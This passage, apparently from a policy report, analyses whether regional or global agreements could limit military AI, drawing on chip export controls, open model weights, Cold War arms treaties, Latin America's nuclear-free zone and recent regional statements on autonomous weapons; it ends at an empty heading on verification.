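The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can change that position without a new law. A bill that would give BIS the authority passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but has not become law.

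American policy has not moved steadily in one direction. In the same month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Lawder and Chiacu quote the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few of them. Other countries that rely on US chip export controls depend on decisions in Washington that they do not control.

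The controls appear to have limited the quantity of compute in China more than they have limited access by its best laboratories. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by a former OpenAI researcher that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If the claim is true, the controls failed to keep leading companies from the chips they most wanted. But China is still short of chips, partly because its chipmakers cannot buy the best manufacturing equipment.

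The Cairo Review argues that the controls drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the dispute, cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and led China to restrict exports of critical minerals. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to building human-level AI with Taiwanese chips. China's foreign ministry objected to the November rule as interference in China's trade with other countries. These reactions matter for arms control because the United States would need China's cooperation for any agreement on advanced AI.

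Suppliers could also use their control over chips to support an agreement, by selling only to states that accepted inspections or by withholding chips from both sides of a regional rivalry. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all of these methods are feasible within about a year and could also help to monitor international agreements. Controlling chip supply would do less to limit drones, which use small, widely available processors. Neighbours would also have reason to distrust a supplier that was arming one of them.

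### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls are less effective when developers publish a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a release as irreversible because websites can take down the files, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The report says the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones and that Chinese developers have become especially important providers of open models.

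The gap between open and closed models can be smaller for particular dangers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of an open model it released in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

The United States has tried to control weights as well as chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open ones. The government never enforced the framework, and the rule of November 2026 removed the export category for model weights. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. A ban could reduce their use in the United States but would not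 remove copies from Pakistan or Brazil.

Chips still matter after a model is released, because they determine how many copies a country can run and whether it can train a better model. A small team planning a cyberattack may need only a few chips, while an army that wants AI throughout its command system needs many more. Chip suppliers therefore have the least influence over dangers that require little computing power.

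### Which states would have to agree?

Whether regional or global limits work better varies even among military uses that involve similar software. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through AI includes the systems for nuclear command. Two nuclear rivals could promise that people will always decide whether to launch, and they would give up little, since each could still retaliate against a third country. The promise would be hard to verify, and it might fail if one rival feared that a third state could attack too fast for people to respond.

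A ban on cyber tools would need far more participants, because tools are easy to copy and an attack can come from almost anywhere. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, finds that states have agreed to binding treaties on some physical weapons, but at best to informal arrangements on information technologies. For cyber operations, United Nations expert groups have recommended confidence-building measures and non-binding restraints. Autonomous weapons don't fit this pattern neatly, since Dumbacher counts them as physical but lists only a political declaration for them. Two rivals could still promise not to attack each other's hospitals or power grids without trying to ban the tools.

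The groupings in the table are inferences from these features. An agreement "could work" if outsiders could not easily defeat it, even though the states concerned might not sign it.

| Object | Smallest group whose agreement could work | Main reason | What would require more states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | Neighbours within range of each other | The danger is local and deployments near a border are visible | A member is arming against an outside power |
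| Nuclear command | Two nuclear rivals, for a promise that people will decide on any launch | Each mainly fears a mistaken launch by the other | One of them automates because of a third nuclear state |
| Cyber tools | Two rivals, for a promise to spare certain targets; nearly all states, for a ban on the tools | Behaviour is easier to limit than software that anyone can copy | Attacks come through third countries or from criminals |
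| Training of advanced AI | The United States and China, with the main chip suppliers and the countries that host large data centres | Few countries have enough chips | Training needs fewer chips, or other countries build up hidden stocks |

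## What does earlier arms control show about regional and global limits?

Both regional and global arms control agreements have succeeded and failed. The record suggests that a limit has to cover the places from which a weapon could threaten the parties, and these often extend beyond the region negotiators are worried about. Negotiators decide separately which states should sign and where the limit should apply. Only the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it covered their missiles worldwide. Three years later, 22 states on two continents signed a treaty on tanks and other conventional weapons that applied only in Europe.

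### From European missiles to a worldwide ban

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to replace its older intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads. A U.S. Department of Defense history of the later negotiations gives the missile's range as 5,000 kilometres, enough to threaten western Europe from the western end of the country and most of Asia from the eastern end. In December 1979 NATO decided that it would seek a negotiated limit and that the United States would station 572 missiles in western Europe from late 1983.

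Some American diplomats recall in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) that Washington at first tended to treat intermediate-range missiles as a European issue and only gradually gave weight to Asian concerns. The Defense Department's history lists worldwide limits among the original American requirements. Both accounts may be right, since Washington could have formally required worldwide limits for years before it cared much about them.

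A limit that applied only in Europe would have been easy to get around. The Soviet Union could have moved its SS-20s east and brought them back in a crisis. It might not have needed to bring them back, because missiles based in the Urals could still have reached Paris, less than 4,000 kilometres away. The agreement would also have exposed China, Japan and South Korea to more missiles while making Europeans safer.

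The Soviet Union first proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side, counting British and French forces towards the Western total. The United States preferred a "zero option", under which neither superpower would have any such missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, and talks resumed only in March 1985. That year Moscow offered to freeze its missiles in Asia if Washington accepted Soviet terms for Europe and the strategic situation in Asia did not change. The second condition would have let Moscow abandon the freeze in response to actions by China or Japan, even if every European state had kept to the agreement.

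Washington replied with a limit of 140 launchers for each side in Europe and proportionate cuts in Asia. Britain, France and the United States were reluctant to sign anything that left out the SS-20s in Asia, according to *Milestones*, a State Department history. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that each country could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union could still have kept 33 SS-20s within range of its Asian neighbours. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a "double global zero", which would eliminate both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles everywhere.

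Asian governments may have helped to bring this about. In December 1987 Edward Rowny, an American arms control adviser, said the worldwide ban would have been impossible without them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aide Hails Asian Role on Nuclear Treaty*, Soviet officials had told the Americans that appeals from China, Japan and South Korea "had some effect". Rowny was trying to please Asian allies, so this is not strong evidence of how much effect they had. A complete ban was also easier to verify, because any SS-20 was a violation once the ban was fully in force. If the Soviet Union had been allowed to keep 33 of them, a satellite photograph of one would not have been evidence of a violation.

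The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by the end of the three-year elimination period, according to Brookings (2016). Inspectors visited missile bases and continuously monitored the gates of former missile factories.

Other countries' missiles stayed outside the treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to include the American-owned warheads for West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, but the United States refused to let a two-party treaty cover another country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising, separately from the treaty, that West Germany would dismantle its missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. West Germany did not have to join the negotiations to do this.

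The INF treaty lasted about three decades. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it with a new cruise missile, and withdrew in August 2019, giving Russia's violation as the official reason. President Trump had also complained that China, which never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty denied to the United States. His complaint suggests that any agreement between two leading powers becomes less attractive to them as others catch up.

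### Tanks behind the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) covered weapons of much shorter range. NATO mainly feared a surprise attack by the Soviet Union's larger land forces. All 16 NATO members and the six Warsaw Pact members signed the treaty in November 1990. The text, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals.

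An alliance could stay within those totals and still prepare an attack by massing its forces at the front. The treaty therefore set further limits for smaller zones, one inside another. In the innermost zone, which included Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each alliance could keep only 7,500 tanks in active units.

Negotiators also found a way to include a country with enemies in two regions. Turkey needed forces against its Middle Eastern neighbours as well as in Europe, so the treaty left out the south-east of the country, near Syria, Iraq and Iran. Tanks that Turkey stationed there did not count towards NATO's allowance.

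The eastern boundary caused much more trouble. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, according to the Federation of American Scientists' online history *Reduction Years*. The signatories exchanged data in Vienna the day before they signed. American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items short, according to another chapter of the history. The number of Soviet units open to inspection had also dropped, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

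Soviet diplomats replied that their army was leaving eastern Europe anyway and that they had told Washington about the transfers in October. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) attributes the transfers to unilateral Soviet cuts and withdrawal agreements with eastern European governments, but also to a wish to avoid destroying the equipment. Officials had told the committee to expect the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 items, but the treaty required it to destroy about 23,000.

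This leakage was huge, but it did not defeat the treaty's purpose. Tanks behind the Urals could not strike Western Europe from there, and bringing thousands of them back would probably give NATO some warning. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that American officials were confident the stored equipment would pose little threat. The Senate committee went further and thought it would be "tragic folly" to dwell on weapons that had left eastern Europe without being destroyed. China and Japan had less reason to be pleased, since much of the equipment was now on their side of the Urals.

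Moscow also tried to exempt equipment that was still in Europe by reassigning it to another service. It transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and gave more than 800 tanks to a new coastal defence force, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. The other signatories insisted that a tank based on land in Europe counted, whichever service owned it. The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to cut its forces by as many weapons as it had reassigned to naval units.

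The Soviet Union also promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the items it had moved east of the Urals, about a quarter of the total, by the end of 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The promise was political, unlike the legally binding settlement on naval units, and NATO could check it only by satellite because its inspectors had no right to go beyond the Urals. The boundary therefore limited what NATO could find out as well as what the Soviet Union had to destroy.

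Another weakness of the treaty was that it assumed two stable alliances. The Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty entered into force, and eight successor states within the zone had to divide its allowances and obligations. They agreed on a division in May 1992, but Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, declared that they had nothing to reduce even though their reported holdings exceeded their ceilings.

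Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and completed its withdrawal in November 2023, according to DW. The United States then suspended its own obligations towards every other member (Sullivan, 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*). Many of those members were its allies. A limit based on the balance between two camps made little sense once the main country in one camp had left.

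### Latin America's arrangement with outside powers

Latin American governments had no nuclear weapons to give up, but outside powers could bring some in. The Soviet Union did so in Cuba in 1962, and the crisis that followed gave the region's governments an urgent reason to act. In the Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, they agreed not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. The treaty could not bind the United States or the Soviet Union by itself, so it included two protocols for countries outside the region.

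Protocol I commits countries that control territory inside the zone, such as France with French Guiana, to keep nuclear weapons out of that territory. Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States have all joined. Under Protocol II, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five had joined by 1979, during the Cold War.

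Latin American states have few means of checking such promises. In 2003 Britain admitted that some of its ships had carried nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic during the 1982 Falklands War, though it maintained that it had not broken its commitments. Argentina, its opponent in that war, was not yet a party to the treaty.

For more than 25 years, the treaty did not fully bind Brazil or Argentina, the region's two leading nuclear states and the two most likely to build a bomb. By default, the treaty would take effect only when every state in the region and all the relevant outside powers had joined. A government could waive this condition and be bound at once, and most did. Brazil ratified the treaty without the waiver, and Argentina did not ratify it in that period. Both had nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit.

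Argentina and Brazil settled the problem largely between themselves. In the 1980s their new civilian presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, including some that had been secret. In 1991 the two countries created a joint inspection agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Later that year they and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global nuclear inspectorate. Both agencies inspect the same sites, try to avoid duplicating work and draw their own conclusions. The Tlatelolco treaty finally took full effect for both countries in 1994.

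The two levels of inspection serve different purposes. Argentina and Brazil each wanted to inspect the other's facilities itself, while other countries had reason to want IAEA inspections too, because they might suspect the pair of covering for each other. Even with this arrangement, Brazil argued with the IAEA in 2004 over how much of the equipment at its Resende enrichment plant inspectors could see, because it wanted to protect the design.

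The visits and the end of military rule came before ABACC, so it should not be credited with ending the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil. The two countries had also never been as hostile as India and Pakistan. Joint inspections probably helped make an existing friendship harder to reverse.

### Why India refuses regional limits

Pakistan regularly proposes UN resolutions supporting regional limits on conventional weapons, and India regularly votes against them. On 2 November 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the latest version by 180 votes to 2, with Israel joining India in opposition, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). The full assembly adopted the 2024 version by 187 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to the UN General Assembly's *Conventional arms control at the regional and subregional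 levels* (2024).

The resolution shares much the same premise as Buzan's theory, that threats to peace mostly arise between states in the same region. It calls for balanced forces at the lowest possible level and assigns a special responsibility to states with larger armed forces, which in South Asia means India. Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* quotes Pakistan's UN mission as saying that such measures offer "practical, cooperative paths to reduce risks".

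India's objection to regional arms control has barely changed in two decades. Verma (2004), in *Explanation of Vote after the vote*, said that India's "security parameters extend beyond South Asia". The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025) calls a regional balance of military capabilities "both unrealistic and unacceptable". Neither statement mentions China, but China is the obvious reason for the objection, since an agreement between India and Pakistan would not bind China.

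The objection also suits India, which has much larger armed forces than Pakistan and would lose that advantage under a regional balance. Pakistan's proposal likewise serves its own interests. These motives don't make either country's arguments wrong, and any Indian government would find the argument about China hard to ignore.

India also objects to the procedure. The resolution asks the UN Disarmament Commission to draft principles for regional agreements, and India points out that the commission already adopted guidelines in 1993, 1999 and 2017. In Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?*, an Indian diplomat suggests that the aim may be "to keep the UN disarmament machinery busy". Other governments seem to share some of these doubts. People familiar with India's position told the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) that the United States voted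 against the paragraph containing this request, while Russia, most EU members and about 50 other states abstained on it. If so, the 180 votes show wide support for the general idea but much less for having the commission draft principles.

The CFE treaty suggests a possible compromise. Turkey kept its south-east out of that treaty's limits, and India and Pakistan could similarly limit forces only near their shared border, leaving India free to station others against China. Pakistan would have good reason to refuse, because it is narrow and most of its important cities are close to India, while India could keep tanks far to the east and bring them back by rail.

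India and Pakistan have had more success with agreements that do not limit their forces. In December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of them every January. They have exchanged the lists every year since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after they fought each other. They also agreed in 1991 to give each other notice of large military exercises, and in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests. A hotline between senior officers, which dates from the 1970s, helped them arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

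These modest agreements include no inspections, the lists are secret, and the notice of missile tests does not cover cruise missiles or drones. They also did not prevent the fighting in 2025. But India could accept all of them without weakening itself against China, which is probably much of the reason they have lasted. India objects to regional limits on forces, but when Pakistan put forward a separate resolution on regional confidence-building measures in 2026, the committee adopted it without a vote.

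### Why some limits held

Lamberth and Scharre offer a general explanation of why arms control succeeds or fails. Their cases range from papal bans on the crossbow to the treaty against cluster munitions. They give particular attention to the years from 1868 to 1938, when the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on new weapons.

In their account, governments have to want a limit and be able to keep it. They are more likely to want one if a weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less likely if it wins battles. Whether they can keep it depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether states can check on each other, and how many countries have to take part.

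Two early cases show how limits on weapons and their use can fail. Before the First World War, European states banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking the rule. In 1940, Britain and Germany were both avoiding attacks on cities until German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ended the mutual restraint by ordering the Blitz.

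Fear of retaliation matters more in these cases than legal form. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Informal understandings have sometimes worked as well as treaties. During the Cold War, the superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. Limiting one weapon also tends to make it easier to limit a related one. The campaign against landmines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

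Lamberth and Scharre do not include whether an agreement is regional or global among their factors. The closest factor is the number of countries, and they think fewer is better. The table applies their main factors to the agreements in this section. The entries are inferences from each agreement's history, not their own judgements.

| | INF | CFE | Tlatelolco, with ABACC | India-Pakistan lists and notices |
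|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value given up** | A useful class of missile, though both sides kept others | Large, but mostly equipment that was leaving eastern Europe anyway | Little, since no member had nuclear weapons | Almost none |
| **Clarity of the rule** | High: no missiles in the banned range | Lower: separate counts by type and zone | High: no nuclear weapons | High: fixed dates and types of event |
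| **Checks** | Inspections on both sides' territory | Inspections west of the Urals, satellites to the east | Neighbours and the IAEA | No inspections |
| **States involved** | 2 | 22 at signature | 33, plus 6 outside powers | 2 |
| **Outcome** | Ended in 2019 | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 | Still in force | Still in operation |

Across these four agreements, the number of member states is a poor predictor of the outcome. The Tlatelolco treaty has far more members than the INF treaty had, and has outlived it. Tlatelolco's members gave up nuclear weapons they did not have, while Russia came to want the missiles that the INF treaty banned. Four agreements are too few for a firm conclusion, and they are not a random sample, since they exclude regions that tried and failed to agree. But they suggest that what states give up by joining can matter more than how many of them join.

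### What carries over to AI

The INF treaty is the most useful precedent for advanced AI because it covered American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles wherever they were deployed. The United States and China could likewise agree to limits on their companies' training of large models in any country, including on rented chips. Countries that host data centres could make supporting promises, as West Germany did, without joining the main negotiations.

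Missiles were much easier to count than AI chips are. They had no civilian use, governments owned them, and they came from a few known factories. Private companies own most AI chips and use them for many harmless purposes. Destroying a Soviet SS-20 missile also removed it for good, whereas deleting one copy of an AI model leaves any other copies intact.

During the 20 months of talks on the CFE treaty, the Soviet Union moved equipment out of the zone the treaty would cover. A company that expected a regional limit on AI could rent computing power elsewhere within days, and copy a finished model abroad even faster. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to move by counting what each party had when the talks began, but they would need reliable records from the start. A dispute like the one over naval tanks could also arise if governments moved military AI projects into civilian laboratories.

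The CFE approach still makes sense for short-range drones. Like tanks, they are dangerous mainly near a border, so neighbours could set lower limits for the zones closest to it. The limits would have to cover all armed drones of a certain size, with or without AI. But drones are much smaller than tanks and easier to hide in a warehouse or bring back in a lorry, so a limit would give less warning of an attack.

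A region that wanted to keep out autonomous weapons could borrow the idea of protocols from the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Its members could renounce the weapons and ask outside powers not to deploy them there or sell them to anyone in the region. Getting enough outsiders to agree would be harder than it was in Latin America, where the protocols needed only six countries. Turkey, Iran, Israel, China and the United States all make military drones, and many more countries could supply the parts. Latin American states also acted before any of them had nuclear weapons, whereas armies in the Middle East and around Ukraine would be giving up drones they depend on every day.

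ABACC's model, in which neighbours inspect each other alongside a global agency, could in principle suit AI. Neighbours' officers might inspect drone bases while an international body kept track of chips. But nuclear inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, which, unlike software, does not change or multiply after they leave. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, so a region with its own inspectors would have no global body to reassure the rest of the world.

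The India-Pakistan agreements would be the easiest to adapt to AI, because they do not depend on counting anything. Two rivals could give notice of large drone exercises, or extend the promise not to attack nuclear facilities to cover cyberattacks by AI systems. Such promises would be hard to verify and would not slow the competition. They might still prevent one side from mistaking an exercise for an attack, and neither side would have to reveal how its systems worked.

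Lamberth and Scharre think that AI resembles the industrial technologies of around 1900 more than it resembles nuclear weapons. If they are right, the INF and Tlatelolco treaties may be too hopeful as precedents, because states of that period often wrote rules for weapons whose development they could not foresee. Negotiations can also be slow compared with progress in AI. The INF treaty came eight years after NATO's 1979 decision. Over eight years, even the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites would cut the number of chips needed to train a given system from 10,000 to two. The trend may not last, but any limit based on a number of chips would need frequent revision, and the parties would have to agree on each revision.

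## What is the case for regional arrangements, and what have regions done?

By December 2026, no regional group of states had agreed to limit its members' military AI. Governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa had met to discuss autonomous weapons, but they used those meetings to call for a worldwide treaty. Other regional bodies had mostly adopted principles or promised to share knowledge. There are still good reasons to act regionally, but they are stronger for small steps that lower the risk of war between neighbours than for regional bans.

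### Why act regionally?

A regional agreement has fewer governments to satisfy. If every state has to be sure that every other state is complying, that means 55 pairs of states among ASEAN's 11 members and 18,528 among the United Nations' 193. This is consistent with Lamberth and Scharre's finding that smaller groups are more likely to succeed. But two enemies may be harder to bring together than dozens of states that have no quarrel. India and Pakistan, for example, have never agreed to limit their forces.

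Neighbours may also share a danger that distant countries hardly notice. Caribbean governments worry that autonomous weapons will reach criminals and complicate policing and border security, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). West African governments expressed a similar fear about criminal networks and terrorists in ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024). (CARICOM is the Caribbean Community, and ECOWAS is the Economic Community of West African States.) But most of these weapons would come from outside these regions, and the West African governments complain that weak international regulation of the arms trade has made their conflicts worse. They could promise each other not to buy certain drones, but a foreign manufacturer could still sell them to an armed group.

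Some regions already have institutions that could help control competition over advanced AI. ECOWAS has had a binding convention on small arms since 2009 that requires members to request an exemption before importing them. It could in principle write a similar rule for armed drones. However, a regional body can lose the members it most needs. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which are all fighting insurgents and have bought Turkish drones, left ECOWAS in January 2025.

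Another argument is that rules should fit local conflicts. UNIDIR (2026) praises the consultations that Kenya hosted for Africa for bringing local perspectives into the global debate. A rule for the Sahel might deal mainly with what armed groups can buy, while a rule for the Korean border would have to cover sentry guns. But states active in several regions could face conflicting rules. UNIDIR also warns that new efforts on military AI need to be coherent now that the United Nations has its own processes.

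Campaigners' main argument for regional arrangements is that they can allow progress while the great powers disagree. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any participant can block a decision. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argue in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that states should move to another forum, and they welcome regional meetings as a sign that many would do so. The British campaign group Article 36 adds in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) that a regional meeting can include Caribbean states that are not represented in the CCW and can give other regions a model to copy.

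A regional ban would leave the strongest military powers free to do as they liked. Docherty and Wareham name ten countries that are investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons, including China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. None of the ten is in Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa. A regional ban might still be worth having, as Latin America's nuclear-free zone was, but it would do nothing to limit competition between the leading powers.

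### Three regional calls for a worldwide treaty

Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué, the first of the three main regional texts, at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States* (2023) calls it the first regional statement on autonomous weapons made outside the United Nations. Thirty-three states joined it, although Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that only 29 from the region took part in the conference. Another 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, sent observers.

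CARICOM members adopted their own declaration that September, and representatives of ECOWAS states followed in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

| | Belén Communiqué | CARICOM Declaration | Freetown Communiqué |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers it stresses** | Dehumanised warfare and a loss of accountability | Criminals and terrorists obtaining the weapons, problems for policing and borders, discrimination | Easy copying and trade, use by armed groups, arms races, damage to regional integration |
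| **Content of the treaty it wants** | Prohibitions and regulations that keep meaningful human control | A ban on uncontrollable weapons and on those used against people, with regulations for the rest | Specific prohibitions and regulations |
| **Where to pursue it** | The CCW and other multilateral forums | The UN General Assembly and other inclusive forums | No forum specified |
| **Promised regional work** | Collaboration towards the treaty | Collaboration towards the treaty | A common regional position on autonomous weapons |
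| **Limits on members' own weapons** | None | None | None |

The three texts differ most in how precisely they describe the treaty. CARICOM's members would ban any autonomous weapon designed or used to apply force against people, even if it worked reliably. The other two groups leave more for negotiators to decide. The governments also stress different dangers, which fit their regions. Caribbean governments, for example, have more reason to think about smuggling and policing than about land warfare.

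None of the texts is a treaty, and none requires a government to give up a weapon, report what it owns or admit an inspector. The West African states came closest to a regional commitment when they promised to work towards a common position, but that position is also meant to help bring about a worldwide treaty. Article 36 welcomed the Belén Communiqué but acknowledged that the communiqué contained no specific roadmap.

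Latin American governments could have used their nuclear-free zone, created by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, as a model for a regional ban on autonomous weapons, but the Belén Communiqué does not create one. One likely reason is that these governments see little danger of war with each other, so mutual promises about autonomous weapons would add little to their security. Another is that a worldwide treaty could bind the countries that make the weapons. A regional ban would also need a definition of an autonomous weapon, and states had not agreed on one in Geneva.

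The idea of a regional declaration did spread. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists further texts from the Americas in 2023, including a resolution of the Organization of American States. West African governments then cited both the Belén and CARICOM texts in their own. This supports Article 36's prediction that other regions would copy the model, though they copied it as a way to campaign for a treaty rather than a way to control weapons.

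### What have the larger regional bodies adopted?

ASEAN's defence ministers have paid more attention to the benefits of military AI. Their joint statement of February 2025 lists arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks (ASEAN, 2025). The ministers accepted that safeguards should include human judgement and control over the use of force, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. They also promised to improve their armed forces' technological capabilities through training, joint research and technology transfer.

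The ASEAN ministers' statement could therefore lead to more military AI in Southeast Asia. Its main purpose is to close the gap between richer and poorer members. A chairman's report from the region's defence institutes, published by the Singapore research school RSIS, also describes this gap as a key challenge. Sharing knowledge might reassure governments that fear falling behind, but it might also give better weapons to neighbours with a border dispute, such as Thailand and Cambodia. The two ASEAN members fought each other in July 2025, five months after the ministers adopted the statement.

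Later meetings added little on AI. In October 2025 Malaysia's defence minister announced another joint statement on AI, which he said balanced innovation with accountability, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). In July 2026 ASEAN's foreign ministers expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on regional and global stability, according to Gokce's *ASEAN meetings in Manila demonstrate consensus-building capacity amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2026). Daily Tribune's *ASEAN defense talks yield new initiatives, security agreements* (2026) lists five new initiatives from the defence ministers' meeting that October, on matters such as exchanges between young officers and protection against chemical and biological threats, but none on AI.

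The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, has held three meetings on AI since 2024. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) describes a change from early enthusiasm to a more cautious view. At the latest meeting, in April 2026, the council supported rules based on humanitarian law and meaningful human control, but its *Communiqué* (2026) gives much more space to Africa's control over its own data, computing and AI industry. The council also asked officials to finish a common African position quickly.

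Dersso and Habu think the council should look more closely at autonomous weapons and at drones, which have become the preferred weapon in several African wars. They also see a risk that the African Union's many AI initiatives will pursue conflicting aims. The council has unusual legal power for a regional body because members agreed in its founding protocol to accept and carry out its decisions. It could try to use that power to restrict a type of weapon, but at its April 2026 meeting it mainly expressed concerns, encouraged governments and gave tasks to African Union officials.

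NATO is a military alliance, so its members coordinate their use of AI partly to fight better. In 2021 they adopted six principles for responsible use:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes the ability to switch a system off
- mitigation of bias

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024. The strategy's principles are political commitments, with no inspectors or penalties to enforce them. They may still influence what armies buy, but they offer Russia little reassurance, because the strategy is also meant to speed up NATO's adoption of AI.

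The European Union has the most binding law on AI of any regional body, but its AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution in 2018 calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

One EU rule on weapons has legal force. The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund bars the fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons if people cannot exercise meaningful control over strikes against humans, with an exception for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. A company that wants money from the fund has to comply, but a member state could still develop the same weapon with its own money. The rule still goes further than the ASEAN, African Union and NATO texts, because officials can enforce it by refusing an application. Other regional bodies that pay for weapons research could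 copy it without negotiating an arms control treaty.

### AI and the proposed Middle East zone

A much more ambitious proposal would make the Middle East a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the systems that deliver them. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for it in 1995. As bin Nasser explains, it is the only proposed zone that would cover all of these weapons. It would include the 22 members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel.

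A conference set up by the UN General Assembly held five sessions between 2019 and 2024. The participants agreed on procedures and began to discuss what a treaty would require and how to verify compliance. Israel, the only state in the region widely believed to have nuclear weapons, attended none of the sessions, so the others have to decide whether to negotiate a treaty without it.

AI could make the negotiations harder by changing what governments want. A state that fell behind its neighbours in military AI might seek a nuclear or chemical weapon to compensate. AI might also make such weapons easier to obtain, for instance by reducing the time and cost of enriching uranium or developing a pathogen. Bin Nasser also considers the possibility that AI could make weapons of mass destruction less attractive, because more accurate missiles and drones could serve some of the purposes for which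 states once wanted those weapons.

He does not know which effect would be stronger. Advanced states could lose interest in the forbidden weapons at the same time as weaker states came to want them more. That would be bad for the zone, which needs all its members to give up these weapons together.

Including delivery systems creates a further problem. Negotiators would have to decide whether an AI-guided drone that normally carries explosives counts as one if it could also carry a chemical agent. A broad definition would cover weapons that armies in the region use constantly, but a narrow one might let a state keep the means of delivery by classifying it as something else.

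Bin Nasser doubts that AI will make governments more eager to agree on the zone. Earlier advances in computing and precision weapons did not noticeably change their willingness, and he expects politics to matter more than technology again. The 2026 war with Iran has given governments a more immediate reason to worry about each other's missiles, but it has also left them with less trust.

#### Could AI help to verify the zone?

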